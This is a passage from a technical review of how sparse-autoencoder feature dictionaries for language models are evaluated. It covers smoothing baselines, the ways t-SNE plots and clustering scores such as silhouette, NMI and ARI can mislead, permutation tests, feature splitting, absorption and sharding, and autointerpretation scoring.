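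The constant part can include the topic, but also the language, style, format and author. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) deliberately uses this effect by training an SAE on the average activation of each conversation turn. The paper describes averaging as a low-pass filter that keeps broad properties and removes detail about single tokens. Some of the resulting features correspond to topics, and others to enthusiastic explanations, outlines with Roman numerals and wrong answers to number puzzles.

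The smoothness scores of the Persistent SAE also depend on accumulation. In Gemma-2-2B, slow features scored 0.034 on the running state but 0.263 on the values before accumulation, which is rougher than the 0.202 for fast features. So the slow features are steady because of the running state, not because the encoder learned features that fire steadily.

### Giving the baselines the same averaging

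A fair comparison gives every representation the same access to earlier tokens. The Temporal SAE and the standard SAEs compute their features from the current activation alone, while a persistent state also contains values from earlier activations. The persistent state can therefore carry information that the current activation has lost, so it is not surprising if it gives a clearer separation than raw activations do.

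Luo and colleagues partly address this in an appendix. They smoothed the feature values of the BatchTopK SAE for Gemma-2-2B with the same update rule, leaving its encoder unchanged. Some versions used one fixed $\lambda$ for all features, and another learned a separate $\lambda_j$ for each. The table shows the variance explained after they refit each smoothed version's decoder, and the AUC for predicting the subject in the joined sequences.

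| Dictionary | Order of features | Variance explained | AUC, 1% of features | AUC, 10% | AUC, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | random | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Smoothed, $\lambda = 0.5$ | random | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Smoothed, $\lambda = 0.9$ | random | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Smoothed, $\lambda = 0.99$ | random | 0.12 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Smoothed, learned $\lambda_j$ | slowest first | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
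| Persistent SAE | random | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Persistent SAE | slowest first | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

With all features, smoothing an ordinary SAE at 0.9 raised the AUC from 0.79 to 0.91, compared with 0.83 for the Persistent SAE. All three fixed smoothing settings beat the Persistent SAE on this measure, so a probe on the whole dictionary identifies the subject better with a simple average than with learned persistence. The drop at 0.99 may be due to the joined texts, since a value takes 69 tokens to halve at that setting and the state still reflects the previous subject after a switch.

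Luo and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the Persistent SAE outperforms these baselines, and it does so on two other properties. The fixed averages reconstruct the activation much less accurately, and only the Persistent SAE concentrates information about the subject in a small group of features that researchers can find without labels. Features in the version with learned $\lambda_j$ can also be ranked by speed, but the slowest 1 per cent reached only 0.56. This suggests that training the encoder together with the coefficients matters, but the version with learned $\lambda_j$ also had far less training. Its coefficients and decoder were fitted in three passes over 890,000 tokens, while the Persistent SAE was trained on about 500 million tokens.

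The advantage over the fixed averages at 1 per cent is harder to interpret, because those baselines' features were in random order. Researchers could instead rank these features by $R_j$, which also requires no labels, or use labels to select the same number of features from every dictionary. The appendix also omits smoothed raw activations, which would show whether a dictionary is needed.

Whether researchers average before or after the encoder also matters. Der and colleagues passed average activations through an SAE trained on single tokens, and its relative reconstruction error was 0.355, compared with 0.162 on single tokens. Average activations are unlike anything in such an SAE's training data. For their comparison of feature descriptions, they therefore summed its feature values over the turn. They also tried taking each feature's highest value, but by inspection this captured the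 broad properties of a turn far less reliably. The pooling method can affect which dictionary looks better, so researchers should use the same one for every dictionary. For a test at individual tokens, the average should include only the current token and earlier ones.

### A new document on the same subject

Another experiment by Luo and colleagues separates subject from smoothing more directly. They followed a 256-token segment of MMLU questions with a new document, either on the same subject or on a different one. The first segment is the same in both versions, so whatever the states carry over from it is also the same. Any difference must come from the new text or from how the model processes it after the old one.

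A feature's "partners" are the eight features that most often fire near it in other documents. In Gemma-2-2B, the partners of features that fired in the first segment were more active when the new document kept the subject, and the difference lasted for up to 256 tokens. The original features showed a smaller difference, and random features with matching speed and frequency showed none. This is better evidence of a link to subject than the 0.57 gap, although it suggests that groups of related features follow the subject more closely than single features do.

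Two documents on one subject still tend to share words, so some partners may respond to vocabulary rather than subject. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend varying the continuity of meaning, the repetition of words and the amount of new information independently. Researchers could do some of this here by adding same-subject pairs that share few content words and different-subject pairs that share many, such as a biology text on cells in a blood sample and a legal text on a blood sample as evidence. If the partners respond to the subject, they should stay active in the same-subject pairs and become less active in the different-subject pairs.

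## What plots and clustering scores measure

The t-SNE plots of Temporal and Persistent SAEs show tokens in groups, but the main text of Bhalla et al. gives no score for how well these groups separate. Clustering scores can measure this separation, but like the plots, they depend on distances between feature vectors, so they mostly measure which distinctions are largest rather than which labels a probe could predict.

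### How t-SNE places the points

Van der Maaten and Hinton introduced t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) in 2008. It turns $n$ vectors $\mathbf{z}_1, \dots, \mathbf{z}_n$ into points $\mathbf{y}_1, \dots, \mathbf{y}_n$ on a plane in five steps.

1. For every token $i$, convert distances into probabilities that favour close neighbours:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\|\mathbf{z}_i - \mathbf{z}_j\|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-\|\mathbf{z}_i - \mathbf{z}_k\|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)} .$$

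2. Choose the width $\sigma_i$ separately for each token, so that the perplexity of these probabilities equals a number set by the user. Perplexity is the exponential of the entropy and works like a count of neighbours. If a token divides its probability equally among 30 others, its perplexity is 30.
3. Average the two directions to get one affinity per pair, $p_{ij} = (p_{j|i} + p_{i|j})/2n$.
4. Place the points on the plane and compute their affinities with a different formula, in which $q_{ij}$ is proportional to $1/(1 + \|\mathbf{y}_i - \mathbf{y}_j\|^2)$.
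5. Move the points, a little at a time, to reduce the mismatch between the two sets of affinities:

$$D(P\|Q) = \sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}} .$$

Each movement in step 5 combines attraction between points whose vectors are neighbours with repulsion between all points. Most programs multiply the attraction by a constant, often 12, during the first iterations. This "early exaggeration" gathers neighbours into tight groups before the final arrangement. The procedure stops when small movements cannot improve the arrangement. A better arrangement may still exist, so different starting positions can produce different plots.

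### Visual impressions that can mislead

The distance between two clusters on the plot is a poor measure of how different they are. At a distance of five widths $\sigma_i$, the exponential in step 1 is about 0.000004, and at ten widths it is 16 orders of magnitude smaller. Both values produce effectively no attraction between points. If the biology cluster lies nearer to law than to history, the starting positions may be the only reason.

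The size of a cluster is equally uninformative, because step 2 adapts the width to each token's surroundings. Suppose two groups are far apart, and the distances within one are ten times as large as those within the other. Its widths are also ten times as large, so the probabilities are the same and t-SNE draws both groups at about the same size.

A clear gap between clusters also doesn't mean a large gap in the data. In step 1, adding a constant $C$ to every squared distance multiplies every term in the fraction by $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$, which cancels. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) uses this to prove that any plot with well-separated clusters could have come from data with almost no separation. The paper includes such an "impostor" of a well-known dataset of 2,638 cells, and its plot was practically indistinguishable from the original's.

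Sparse features can produce such a shift. Suppose each topic has one feature, with value 1 on all its tokens, and every token also has active features that it shares with no other token. If these private features have a total squared length of 1 per token, tokens on the same topic are 1.41 apart and tokens on different topics are 2 apart. If the total is 9, the distances are 4.24 and 4.47. Every squared distance has risen by 16, so t-SNE treats the two cases identically, although topic barely affects the distances in the second case.

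Plots are also unreliable when the vectors are all about equally far apart. Bergam and colleagues changed the squared distances between 200 equidistant points by about 1 per cent, and the plots looked completely different depending on the change. Li and Mossel (2026) prove in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* that for more than three equidistant points, the best possible plot puts them all in the same place. They prove nearly the same for large random samples from a high-dimensional sphere. They acknowledge that the usual procedure may stop before it reaches the best plot, at a more informative one.

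Feature vectors may be close to this situation. If two tokens each have 20 active features chosen at random from 16,000, the chance that they share any is about 2.5 per cent. Real tokens share more because some features are common, but many pairs will still share few or none.

A single unusual token can also hide clusters in a t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues plotted 400 points from two groups in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated the groups clearly. When they added one point at the overall mean, the two clusters disappeared. In so many dimensions, the mean was closer to most points than they were to each other, so it became their nearest neighbour. BatchTopK dictionaries could produce similar points, because some tokens have only one active feature. If most vectors have length $r$ and share no features, they are $1.41r$ apart, but each is only about $r$ from a nearly empty vector.

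t-SNE tends to hide true outliers. Step 2 gives even a very remote token a full set of neighbours, and t-SNE has to place the token near some of them. Bergam and colleagues compared t-SNE with principal components on a sample of 5,050 users of a financial service, 50 of them fraudulent. The principal components separated most of the fraudsters from the other users, while t-SNE mixed the two groups.

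Perplexity needs particular care when a test has several tokens from each document. If each question contributes 20 tokens, every token has 19 others from the same question. At a perplexity of 10, those 19 can supply all of a token's neighbours, which favours one island per question. At a perplexity of 50, the neighbours must include tokens from other questions, and the islands may merge into larger ones. A plot of the same activations could therefore seem to show context or topic depending on the perplexity.

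Plots can still be a good way to discover groupings that nobody thought to label. Li and Mossel, and Bergam and colleagues, cite earlier proofs that t-SNE shows clusters when the data has round, well-separated ones, although those proofs assume much stronger early exaggeration than programs use in practice. Anyone who presents a plot as evidence should show versions made with several perplexities and starting positions, and should compute all scores from the original vectors, because the plot's distortions affect any score computed from its coordinates. Bergam and colleagues prove that a plot can have a perfect silhouette score of 1 even when the score of the underlying data is arbitrarily close to 0.

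### Scoring the labels or scoring clusters

The silhouette score measures how well a grouping fits the distances. For token $i$, let $d_i^{\text{own}}$ be its average distance to the other tokens in its group, and $d_i^{\text{near}}$ its average distance to the tokens of the nearest other group. Then

$$s_i = \frac{d_i^{\text{near}} - d_i^{\text{own}}}{\max(d_i^{\text{own}},\, d_i^{\text{near}})} ,$$

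and the overall score is the average over tokens. It is near 1 for compact, distant groups, near 0 for overlapping ones, and negative when tokens are closer to another group than to their own. In the example with private features, the silhouette score for topic is 0.29 when their squared length is 1, and 0.05 when it is 9, so it registers the difference that t-SNE cannot.

The groups in this formula can come from the labels or from an algorithm such as $k$-means, which places $k$ centres to minimise the total squared distance from tokens to their nearest centre. These two choices give different measurements, and comparing an algorithm's clusters directly with the labels gives a third.

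| Groups | Score | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Topic labels | Silhouette | Whether tokens on one topic are closer to each other than to the nearest other topic |
| Clusters from an algorithm | Silhouette | Whether the clusters are compact and separate, whatever they represent |
| Clusters compared with topic labels | NMI, ARI and similar scores | Whether the clusters match the topics |

The first two can disagree about which method is better. *Breaking the Reclustering Barrier in Centroid-based Deep Clustering* (2024) compares a method for clustering images with an improved version. It reports that, on pictures of traffic signs, the improved version had significantly higher accuracy and a higher silhouette score for the true labels, but the older version had a higher silhouette score for the clusters each method found. Compact clusters can be wrong, so a paper that reports a silhouette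 score has to state whether it used the true labels or the clusters found.

The silhouette score was designed for choosing the number of clusters in one set of vectors, and it can be unreliable when used with labels to compare different sets. Rautenstrauch and Ohler (2025), in *Shortcomings of silhouette in single-cell integration benchmarking*, examined this use in biology, where researchers combine measurements of cells from several laboratories and want cells of the same type to end up close together. On bone marrow data, the silhouette score for cell type was nearly the same before integration as after a poor integration. It gave the expected ranking on an atlas of breast tissue, where cell types were well separated. NMI and ARI gave the expected ranking throughout.

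Comparing topic labels across dictionaries uses the score in the same way. According to Rautenstrauch and Ohler, the score is higher for compact, round groups, but groups defined by labels can have any shape. A topic with several distinct subtopics would score badly even if none of them overlapped with another topic.

The silhouette score also compares each token's own group only with the nearest other group. Suppose a test has ten MMLU categories, the high-school and college versions of five sciences, and the features separate the sciences perfectly but not the levels. Each category then overlaps with one other, so the silhouette score is about 0, the same as if all ten were mixed together. Merging the levels would raise it close to 1. Rautenstrauch and Ohler call this the nearest-cluster issue and suggest averaging the distance over all other groups instead.

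### Comparing clusters with labels

External scores, which compare clusters with known labels, are either based on information or on pairs. Let $C$ be the label of a random token and $K$ its cluster. Rosenberg and Hirschberg (2007), in *V-Measure*, define two properties of a good clustering:

$$h = 1 - \frac{H(C \mid K)}{H(C)}, \qquad c = 1 - \frac{H(K \mid C)}{H(K)} .$$

Homogeneity, $h$, is 1 when every cluster contains only one label. Completeness, $c$, is 1 when all tokens with the same label are in the same cluster. Either score is easy to maximize alone, by giving every token its own cluster for homogeneity or putting all tokens in one cluster for completeness. The V-measure is the harmonic mean of the two, $2hc/(h+c)$.

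Normalised mutual information (NMI) starts from the information that clusters and labels share, $\text{MI} = H(C) - H(C \mid K)$, and divides it by the average of the two entropies:

$$\text{NMI} = \frac{\text{MI}}{\tfrac{1}{2}\,[H(C) + H(K)]} .$$

With this average, NMI equals the V-measure. Some papers use a different average, such as $\sqrt{H(C)H(K)}$, and their values are not directly comparable.

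Random clusters also share some information with the labels by chance, especially when there are many clusters and few tokens. Adjusted mutual information (AMI) subtracts the expected amount:

$$\text{AMI} = \frac{\text{MI} - \mathbb{E}[\text{MI}]}{\tfrac{1}{2}\,[H(C) + H(K)] - \mathbb{E}[\text{MI}]} .$$

The documentation of scikit-learn, a software library, gives an example in which six points have the labels 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and the clusters 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2. Their V-measure is 0.52, but their AMI is 0.23.

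The adjusted Rand index (ARI) uses pairs of tokens. The Rand index (RI) is the share of all pairs on which labels and clusters agree, either because both put the two tokens together or because both keep them apart. Most pairs are apart in any fine grouping, so this share is high even for poor clusters. The adjusted version corrects for that:

$$\text{ARI} = \frac{\text{RI} - \mathbb{E}[\text{RI}]}{1 - \mathbb{E}[\text{RI}]} .$$

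Some older scores first match each label to its best cluster. Rosenberg and Hirschberg show that these scores do not measure anything outside the matched clusters. In one of their examples, two clusterings both have a matching score of 0.6, but the V-measure is 0.14 for one and 0.39 for the other, whose clusters each mix fewer labels.

### Clusters that know nothing about topic

Document clusters can be mistaken for topic clusters. Suppose a test has 5 topics, 20 questions per topic and 20 tokens per question, and an algorithm finds exactly one cluster for each question. The clusters are otherwise unrelated, so a biology question is no closer to other biology questions than to history questions. The features have then recovered context perfectly but have not recovered topic at all.

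Scored against topic, the clusters still do well on some measures. Each one contains a single question and so a single topic, which makes homogeneity 1.00. A token's topic leaves 20 possible clusters out of 100, so completeness is

$$c = 1 - \frac{\log 20}{\log 100} = 0.35 .$$

NMI, their harmonic mean, is 0.52. The Rand index is 0.81, but its expected value is 0.79, so the ARI is only 0.07.

AMI is meant to correct for such accidents, but it is still near 0.50. The correction treats single tokens as the units assigned by chance. If 2,000 tokens were dealt at random into clusters of 20, nearly every cluster would mix topics, so the expected mutual information is only about 0.10, compared with an observed 1.61. In the real data, all 20 tokens of a question share a topic by construction. The independent units are therefore questions, as they are when counting the effective number of examples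 for a probe.

The silhouette score of the topic labels has a milder version of this problem. If all tokens of a question coincide and all questions are equally far apart, a token is still slightly closer on average to its own topic than to other topics, because its topic includes its own question. The score is then 0.05 with 20 questions per topic and 0.24 with four, even though questions on the same topic are unrelated.

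### Shuffling topics between documents

A permutation test with the right units solves the problem. Researchers keep the clusters fixed, shuffle the topic labels among whole questions so that all tokens of a question move together, and compute the score again. After $B$ shuffles, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{shuffled scores at least as high as the real one}\}}{1 + B} .$$

In the invented test, every shuffle gives the same homogeneity, completeness, NMI, AMI and ARI as the real labels, because each question still has one topic and each topic still has 20 questions. The p-value is 1, so the clusters provide no evidence of topic structure.

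The table compares this case with two others. In the second case, the algorithm merges questions into pairs that share a topic. In the third, it finds the five topics.

| Clusters | Homogeneity | Completeness | ARI | NMI | Average NMI after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per question | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| One per pair of questions on the same topic | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
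| One per topic | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

The gap between real and shuffled scores is more informative than the real score alone. The pairs have an NMI of 0.58, hardly higher than the 0.52 for single questions, but they are strong evidence of topic structure because shuffling lowers their score to 0.38.

The same shuffle works for silhouette scores and for the colours on a plot. With 100 question islands placed at random, about one in five has a nearest neighbour on the same topic, and a reader may mistake a few such pairs for topic clusters. If the real plot shows anything about topic, it should stand out from several versions with shuffled colours.

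A permutation test should keep documents that quote the same source together when shuffling labels, as when splitting data for a probe. Shuffling document IDs among documents cannot test a context label, because it only renames the groups. Part of speech varies within a document, so it needs a different shuffle, such as exchanging tags among occurrences of the same word. A low p-value for topic does not rule out confounds such as question format.

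### The larger distinction wins

A second invented example shows that clustering and decodability are different. Every token has two feature values, $(\pm a, \pm b)$. The sign of the first value gives the token's topic, and the sign of the second gives its part of speech. Each of the four points has the same large number of tokens.

Half the tokens on a given token's topic are at the same point and the other half are $2b$ away, so the average distance is $b$. Of the tokens on the other topic, half are $2a$ away and half are $2\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$ away. The silhouette score for topic is therefore

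$$s_{\text{topic}} = 1 - \frac{b}{a + \sqrt{a^2 + b^2}} ,$$

and exchanging $a$ and $b$ gives the score for part of speech. The table also shows the ARI of the best two clusters from $k$-means, which divides the tokens along the longer side of the rectangle.

| $a$ | $b$ | Silhouette, topic | Silhouette, part of speech | ARI, topic | ARI, part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.28 | 0.84 | 0 | 1 |
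| 3 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.28 | 1 | 0 |

A linear probe recovers both labels perfectly in both rows, because it only needs the sign of one value. The rows contain the same information at different scales. As the scale changes, the silhouette score changes gradually, but the ARI jumps from one extreme to the other because two clusters can match only one of the labels.

With four clusters, $k$-means would find the four points whichever distinction is larger, and both labels would have an NMI of 0.67 and an ARI of 0.50. So an ARI of 0 for topic at two clusters doesn't mean that the vectors contain no topic groups, which is a reason to try more clusters than the label has values.

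Weng, An and colleagues (2025), in *Clustering Properties of Self-Supervised Learning*, found a similar gap in trained image models. They compared the main network's output with a hidden layer one linear layer after it. Linear classifiers were almost equally accurate on the two, but the hidden layer had notably worse clustering scores.

The same problem affects plots that compare Temporal SAEs with other dictionaries. If the contrastive loss only made topic features larger relative to grammatical ones, topic clusters would look much clearer even though topic was no easier to decode. The plots therefore need to be shown with probe results, which measure how well topic can be decoded.

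### Distances between sparse features

Since scale decides the result, the choice of distance measure matters. The most common choice is between Euclidean distance and cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity. Euclidean distance depends on the length of the vectors, so it can place two tokens far apart even if the feature values of one are exactly five times those of the other. Their cosine distance would be zero. Cosine distance therefore suits questions about which features are active, and in what proportions. It also prevents nearly empty vectors from becoming the nearest neighbour of every other vector. In Rautenstrauch and Ohler's tests, replacing Euclidean with cosine distance helped their modified silhouette score distinguish good results from bad ones.

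#### Frequently active features

A feature that is active on most tokens at varying strength can make tokens on different topics look more alike than tokens on the same topic, whether measured by Euclidean distance or cosine similarity. Suppose such a feature ranges from 2 to 6, and each topic has its own feature with value 1. Two tokens on the same topic can then be 4 apart in Euclidean distance, while two tokens on different topics can be only 1.41 apart. Cosine similarity is 0.97 for two tokens on different topics if the common feature is 6 on both, but 0.96 for two tokens on the same topic if the common feature is 6 on one and 2 on the other.

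Subtracting the mean removes what all tokens share, but not this variation. A simple check is to compute each feature's share of the total variance, then recompute the scores without the few largest contributors. If the topic score changes a lot, those features should be examined before anyone draws conclusions from it. They shouldn't be dropped automatically, because a frequent feature may carry real information, such as the language of the text.

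#### Scaling

Dividing every feature by its standard deviation gives more weight to rare features. If a feature has the value $v$ on a share $p$ of tokens and is otherwise 0, its standard deviation is $v\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. After the division, its active value is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This is 2.5 for a topic feature active on 20 per cent of tokens, and 31.6 for a feature that responds to one word and is active on 0.1 per cent. The word feature then adds about 160 times as much to a squared distance. Dividing by each feature's typical active value avoids this, as does replacing all active values with 1.

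#### Features that split a topic

Splitting a topic into narrow features can lower a dictionary's silhouette score. In an extreme case, each biology token activates a different feature with value $r$, logic tokens activate none of these features, and all other activations are the same across tokens. Biology tokens are then $1.41r$ apart but only $r$ from the logic tokens, so their silhouette score is −0.29. The logic tokens all have the same vector, so they score 1. A linear probe can still separate the topics perfectly by adding up the biology features.

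*An upper bound on the silhouette evaluation metric for clustering* (2025) warns that even a desirable grouping can have negative silhouette scores when groups differ in diameter or are much longer in some directions than in others.

One remedy is to measure distances between reconstructions, $\|\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}(\mathbf{z}_i - \mathbf{z}_j)\|$, instead of between feature vectors. Features with similar decoder directions then count as similar, so splitting a topic across several features lowers the score less. But distances between good reconstructions are close to distances between the original activations, so the score would mostly describe the language model's activations rather than the dictionary.

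### Group sizes and the number of clusters

Large groups dominate the usual silhouette score because it averages over tokens. Suppose 900 nouns have an average score of 0.6 and 100 adverbs have one of −0.2. The overall average is 0.52, although the adverbs are closer to the nouns than to each other. Averaging the two groups' scores gives 0.20. *Composite Silhouette* (2026) points out that this second method can give too much weight to very small groups. Reporting each group's score separately avoids having to choose between the two averages.

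ARI is even more sensitive to group size. A group with ten times as many tokens has about 100 times as many pairs of tokens, so a dictionary can have a high ARI for part of speech even if its clusters fail to separate out any rare tag. Using equal numbers of tokens per label removes this effect for topic. For part of speech, it also changes the natural mix of words, so the balanced and unbalanced scores are both worth reporting.

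Unequal groups also make it harder to choose the number of clusters. Researchers often try several numbers and keep the one with the highest silhouette score. In *When Does the Silhouette Score Work?*, Teng, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested this method on simulated networks, where clusters are sets of closely linked nodes. It worked well when the clusters were similar in size and clearly separated. When one cluster contained most of the nodes, it often found too few clusters, because merging small ones raised the score. In one setting, the method chose the correct number in about 85 per cent of runs but did not reliably recover the right clusters, with an average ARI of only around 0.68. Networks differ from feature vectors, but Teng and colleagues trace the bias to the formula for the score, which is the same for both.

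When the test data has labels, researchers have less need to choose a single number of clusters. They can run $k$-means with as many clusters as there are labels, then with half, twice and five times as many, and plot the scores for each dictionary. Homogeneity usually rises and completeness falls as the number of clusters grows, so NMI can peak and then decline. Stirn, Rajagopal and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in *VampPrior Unleashed*, where NMI on two ten-class image datasets was highest with 10 to 20 clusters and fell steadily beyond that. Critics also say the V-measure favours many small clusters, so comparing dictionaries at different numbers of clusters would be unfair. Each setting needs several runs because $k$-means results depend on the starting centres.

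Long before feature dictionaries existed, linguists met these problems in part-of-speech induction, the task of grouping words into grammatical classes without labelled examples. A common score labelled each cluster with its most frequent tag and counted the words that were then tagged correctly. This score tends to rise as clusters are added. In *Two Decades of Unsupervised POS Induction*, Christodoulopoulos, Goldwater and Steedman (2010) tested seven systems from nearly 20 years with a range of scores, because earlier papers had used different ones and were hard to compare. Some of the oldest and simplest systems did surprisingly well.

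Later work started with a model's own clusters and examined what they represent. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) clustered the vectors that BERT computes for words in context and had people describe the clusters. Some combined meaning, grammar and word form, and others matched categories absent from standard tag sets, such as kinds of animals. Such clusters would lower the scores against both topic and part of speech, even though people could recognise what their members had in common.

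## From separated labels to interpretable features

Clusters and dense probes describe whole feature vectors, but interpretability usually depends on what individual features represent. To check this, researchers examine when each feature fires and how altering it changes the model's output.

### Rotating the features

Suppose researchers replace every feature vector $\mathbf{z}$ with $\mathbf{Q}\mathbf{z}$, where $\mathbf{Q}$ is a rotation matrix, so that $\mathbf{Q}^\top\mathbf{Q}$ is the identity. The distance between any two tokens stays the same:

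$$\|\mathbf{Q}\mathbf{z}_i - \mathbf{Q}\mathbf{z}_j\|_2^2 = (\mathbf{z}_i - \mathbf{z}_j)^\top \mathbf{Q}^\top \mathbf{Q}\,(\mathbf{z}_i - \mathbf{z}_j) = \|\mathbf{z}_i - \mathbf{z}_j\|_2^2 .$$

The silhouette score, $k$-means and t-SNE depend only on these distances, so they give the same results before and after the rotation, apart from differences caused by random starting points. The rotation can completely change the features, however. In this invented example, each of four topics starts with its own feature.

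| Topic | Original features | Rotated features |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1, 0, 0, 0 | ½, ½, ½, ½ |
| History | 0, 1, 0, 0 | ½, −½, ½, −½ |
| Law | 0, 0, 1, 0 | ½, ½, −½, −½ |
| Maths | 0, 0, 0, 1 | ½, −½, −½, ½ |

Before and after the rotation, tokens on different topics are 1.41 apart and the silhouette score is 1. But after the rotation, the first feature has the same value on every token, and each of the others separates two topics from the other two.

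The rotation doesn't affect a dense linear probe's performance either. If the weights $\mathbf{w}$ work on the original features, the weights $\mathbf{Q}\mathbf{w}$ give the same predictions on the rotated ones and have the same length, so their L2 penalty is the same. But the balanced accuracy of a one-feature probe for history falls from 1.00 to 0.83.

An SAE could not learn this rotated dictionary, because an SAE's feature values are never negative, and a rotation that keeps every non-negative vector non-negative can only reorder the features. The rotated dictionary is also less sparse, with four active features per token instead of one. But the clustering scores don't depend on non-negativity or sparsity, and even together these properties don't guarantee meaningful features. The crossed dictionary in the first section had both, but none of its features stood for a topic.

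Some published scores use combinations of many features as axes. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compressed each feature vector to 50 such combinations before computing silhouette scores. This is reasonable for comparing distances, but the scores don't describe any single feature.

### How well one feature matches one label

The most direct check treats a feature's firing as a prediction of the label. For a biology feature,

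$$\text{precision} = P(\text{biology} \mid \text{fires}), \qquad \text{recall} = P(\text{fires} \mid \text{biology}) .$$

Precision depends on how common the label is. Suppose a feature fires on 60 per cent of biology tokens and 1 per cent of all others. In a test with five equally common topics, its precision is 94 per cent. In general text where biology makes up 1 per cent of tokens, the same feature's precision is 38 per cent. A balanced test therefore overstates how precise features will be in use.

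Precision also depends on the firing threshold, since a feature's strongest responses are often its purest. Cho and colleagues' lexical purity score covers only the 20 tokens that activate a feature most strongly, so a feature with a perfect score could still respond weakly to hundreds of other words. Researchers can choose the threshold on one set of documents and measure precision and recall on another.

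Recall can depend on wording, which Wang and colleagues tested by comparing token-level SAEs with "chunk-level" ones, which encode the average activation over 32 to 512 consecutive tokens. Their Mean-Chunk SAE reconstructs this average, and their Cross-Chunk SAE predicts the average of a neighbouring chunk. From each dictionary, they chose one feature to detect each of five kinds of reasoning, such as backtracking, in which a text revises an earlier plan. They set each feature's threshold so that it fired on at most 5 per cent of 208 unrelated documents. For each kind of reasoning, a language model then rewrote 100 held-out passages in two ways. One version kept the reasoning but avoided cue words such as "wait", and the other kept cue words without the reasoning.

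The Mean-Chunk feature for backtracking still detected 66 per cent of passages without the cue words, while the BatchTopK and Temporal SAE features detected under 5 per cent. However, the test favours chunk-level features, because the cue-only passages had to include words that strongly activated the two token-level dictionaries, and the passages without cue words had to avoid such words. The combined score is the average of recall on the passages without cue words and the share of cue-only passages that the feature correctly ignores. A feature that never fires therefore scores 50 per cent, which is higher than the scores for BatchTopK (46.6) and the Temporal SAE (25.9).

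### One concept spread over several features

When a feature has high precision but low recall, other features often cover the rest of the concept. The next table shows invented dictionaries that represent biology in different ways.

| How the dictionary handles biology | Precision of the main feature | Its recall | Recall of all the relevant features |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature for biology | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
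| Splitting: equal features for genetics, ecology and physiology | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Absorption: a biology feature that is silent on words with their own features | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Sharding: one feature for biology in statements, one for biology in questions | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Mixing: one feature for biology and law, which are equally common | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Splitting may do little harm, because genetics is itself a useful concept. Absorption is more misleading, because the description "biology" looks right wherever the feature fires, but someone who uses the feature to find biology texts will miss a fifth of the tokens for no obvious reason. A topic probe with several features recovers the missed tokens, so the problem doesn't show up in the probe's accuracy.

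*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes sharding as a separate fault. Sharded features have nearly the same decoder direction, so they add the same content to the reconstruction, but their encoders activate them in different contexts. An explanation of the model's output then includes whichever shard was active, along with an irrelevant condition such as "in questions".

Zhang and Wang's example is a pair of features from a TopK SAE for Pythia-160m. One fires on definite articles and the other on possessives such as "whose". In the test text, the two features fired 316 and 57 times, but only seven times together. Their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74, and their encoder directions 0.21. Zhang and Wang separately added each decoder direction to the model's activations at places where neither feature was active. Both additions raised the model's score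 for the word "aim" by a similar amount, and the overall changes in its output had a cosine similarity of 0.94.

The pair shows that features with separate firing patterns can have nearly the same effect. This may not be a fault, since articles and possessives are different grammatical classes and a linguist might call this splitting. In a wider analysis of feature pairs with similar decoder directions, 21.5 per cent fired at largely separate positions, as in sharding. In another 15.3 per cent, one feature fired mostly where the other did.

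### Describing features with a language model

Topic and part-of-speech labels cover few of the features in a large dictionary. Autointerpretation needs no such labels, because a language model proposes a description of each feature. In the usual method, which Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023, the model receives the texts that activate the feature most strongly and describes what they share. A judge, usually also a language model, then uses only the description to predict the feature's activity on new texts. The autointerpretation score measures how accurate these predictions are.

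The choice of new texts strongly affects the score. If a feature fires on one token in 10,000, 99 per cent of random 100-token samples contain none of its firings, and a judge that always answers "no" gets a perfect score on them. Zhang and Wang point out that this can let a false description pass, and that features which nearly always fire have the opposite problem. Wang and colleagues avoid both problems by giving the judge four passages where the feature is active and four where it is not. Their score is the harmonic mean of the share of active passages that the judge accepts and the share of inactive ones that it rejects. A description such as "English prose" fits all eight passages, so it scores zero.

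Scores also depend on the judge. Bhalla and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B to write and judge descriptions, while Luo and colleagues used the smaller gpt-4o-mini as a judge. Both groups scored BatchTopK, Matryoshka and Temporal SAEs for the same two language models, and all six scores were 0.02 to 0.06 higher in the second paper. On Gemma-2-2B, the three designs tied at 0.83 in the first paper but ranged from 0.85 to 0.89 in the second. The two groups also trained their own dictionaries and used different scoring procedures, so the judge may not explain the whole shift. Still, the shift is as large as the differences between designs, so scores from different papers are unsuitable for ranking the designs.

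Single-token features provide a rough check on the descriptions, because what they respond to is fairly clear. Cho and colleagues found that in GPT-2 Small, the public description contained the feature's top word for 64 per cent of single-token features and 8 per cent of other features. Some of the remaining descriptions may be correct but worded differently, such as "definite article" for "the".

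### Separating surface rules from concepts

A feature's description can be accurate and still trivial. One of the features that Luo and colleagues list with a perfect score is for the string "function" in JavaScript code. If the aim is to find features for what a text means, the test also has to check whether a simple rule about wording or format would explain when a feature fires.
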